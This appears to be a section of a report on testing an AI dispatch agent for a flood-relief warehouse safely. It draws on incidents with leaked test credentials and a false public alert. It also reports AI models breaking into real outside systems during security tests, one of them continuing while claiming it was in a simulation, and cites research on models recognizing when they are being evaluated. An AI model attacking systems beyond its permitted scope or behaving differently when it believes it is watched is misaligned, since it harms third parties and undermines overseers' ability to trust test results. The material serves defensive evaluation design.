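Test keys can end up in real products. The CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) describes computers that shipped with test keys in their firmware, the software that starts the machine. Anyone who obtained the private half of such a key could sign malicious software that runs before the operating system loads. Many of the keys were labeled "DO NOT TRUST", but no program checked for the label. The safeguard is to issue test credentials from a separate authority that the production system doesn't recognize, so that the system rejects any test key left in by mistake.

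Code that bypasses a check during testing can also become a way in if it ships with the product. A Cisco product for managing phone calls shipped with a fixed login for its most powerful account, and customers could not change or delete that login, according to NIST (2025). NCSC Ireland, the national cybersecurity center, says the login was "reserved for use during development". A warehouse might create the same weakness by adding a switch that skips the identity check to simulate an outage. Cutting the connection from outside, as Iannillo and colleagues' program does, is safer because the agent's own software then needs no such switch. Before release, someone should also try every development login on the finished product.

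Tests can reach real people by mistake. At each shift change in Ontario's emergency center, staff logged in to the live alert system to check their access, then sent a practice alert on the training system. On January 12, 2020, an employee who believed they had switched to the training system chose a prepared message about the Pickering nuclear plant and sent it to the public. The Government of Ontario found that the two systems shared logins and message templates, looked alike and could be open at the same time. One person could send an alert alone. Staff took 108 minutes to send a correction, partly because supervisors were unsure how to do it, although a written procedure existed.

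Separate logins and the word "exercise" in every practice message would each have made that mistake much harder to make. To guard against a similar delay, staff should practice canceling an alert as well as sending one.

AI agents can reach real targets during a test even if no one directs them there. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. In one incident, the model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. An isolated copy therefore needs a network block that the agent can't lift, and invented names that someone has checked against real ones. Anthropic says it has since hardened its test environments. Southern reported that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations after separate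 cases involving real websites.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security exercise with internet access deliberately left on, and agents acted against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within its limits. AISI is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution. That last check is especially important in emergency tests, because they remove the normal route on purpose. Every case should leave the agent an acceptable way to finish, even if only to reserve the stock and keep calling for help.

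In the warehouse, the test copy would use fictional clinics, phone numbers that ring on the testers' desks and a dispatch program with no link to the boats. Its credentials would work only there.

Publishing test scenarios can weaken the tests over time, because attackers can study them and models may have read them in training. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists recall of known benchmarks as one way models recognize a test. The warehouse can publish its methods and results but keep some cases private and replace them after use. An outside reviewer should see the private cases to judge whether they are good tests.

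### Agents that recognize a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed records of both to 12 models. Given a random record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

It is less clear whether they then behave differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which changing a model's internal sense of being tested shifted its safety-related behavior. The size and direction of the shift varied between models. Adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which compliance rates changed by more than 1% in only 5 of 25 models. However, *A Calibrated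 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

An agent might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or recklessly because it thinks nothing is real. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. So its stated belief may not have caused its actions, and just making a test look more realistic may not change the result much.

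The warehouse can use real message formats in its tests and compare the agent's conduct there with logs from ordinary days. A large difference would be a reason to trust the tests less. The safety of the stock should not depend on the agent's opinion of whether a flood is real, and the limits in the dispatch software work the same way whether it is or not.

### What should block release

Some failures should block release even if they happen only once: the system acts outside its authorized scope, an override works after its expiry, a production system accepts a test credential, or an override leaves no log. Zabolotnii's argument against weighted scores applies here, because a fast response time can't make up for a login that anyone can use.

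The managers should also set a firm limit on wrongful refusals before the test and compare it with the upper bound, not the observed rate. Boxes sent to impostors within the rule are harder to rule out completely, so they need a limit on their rate as well as the cap of ten.

Holding back a release leaves the warehouse using its old rule in the next flood. If that rule refuses more genuine clinics than the new agent would, a partial release may be better, with a person approving each box at first. *Trust Before Autonomy* proposes this kind of approach, in which an agent gains independence one step at a time and loses it after a failure.

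A test result applies to the version the testers ran. Changing only the software around a model can alter its behavior. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 in one agent program completed 28.1% of the permitted tasks that looked risky, and in another it completed 36.6%.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model, instructions or agent software | The whole matched set, including cases nobody has used before |
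| New scope, quantity or time limit | The proof, and requests just inside and just outside the limit |
| New directory, data format or network | Missing fields and cut connections |
| New staff or phone numbers | The call list, the approval channel under load, and a drill |
| A repaired failure | The failed case, its matched twin and new cases of the same kind |
| A real emergency | A replay of its requests, with new cases from the review of its overrides |

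Some changes happen without anyone at the warehouse deciding to make them. Certificates expire, clinics move, and the supplier may update the model. The warehouse should therefore also run the matched set on a fixed schedule, including one run shortly before the flood season.
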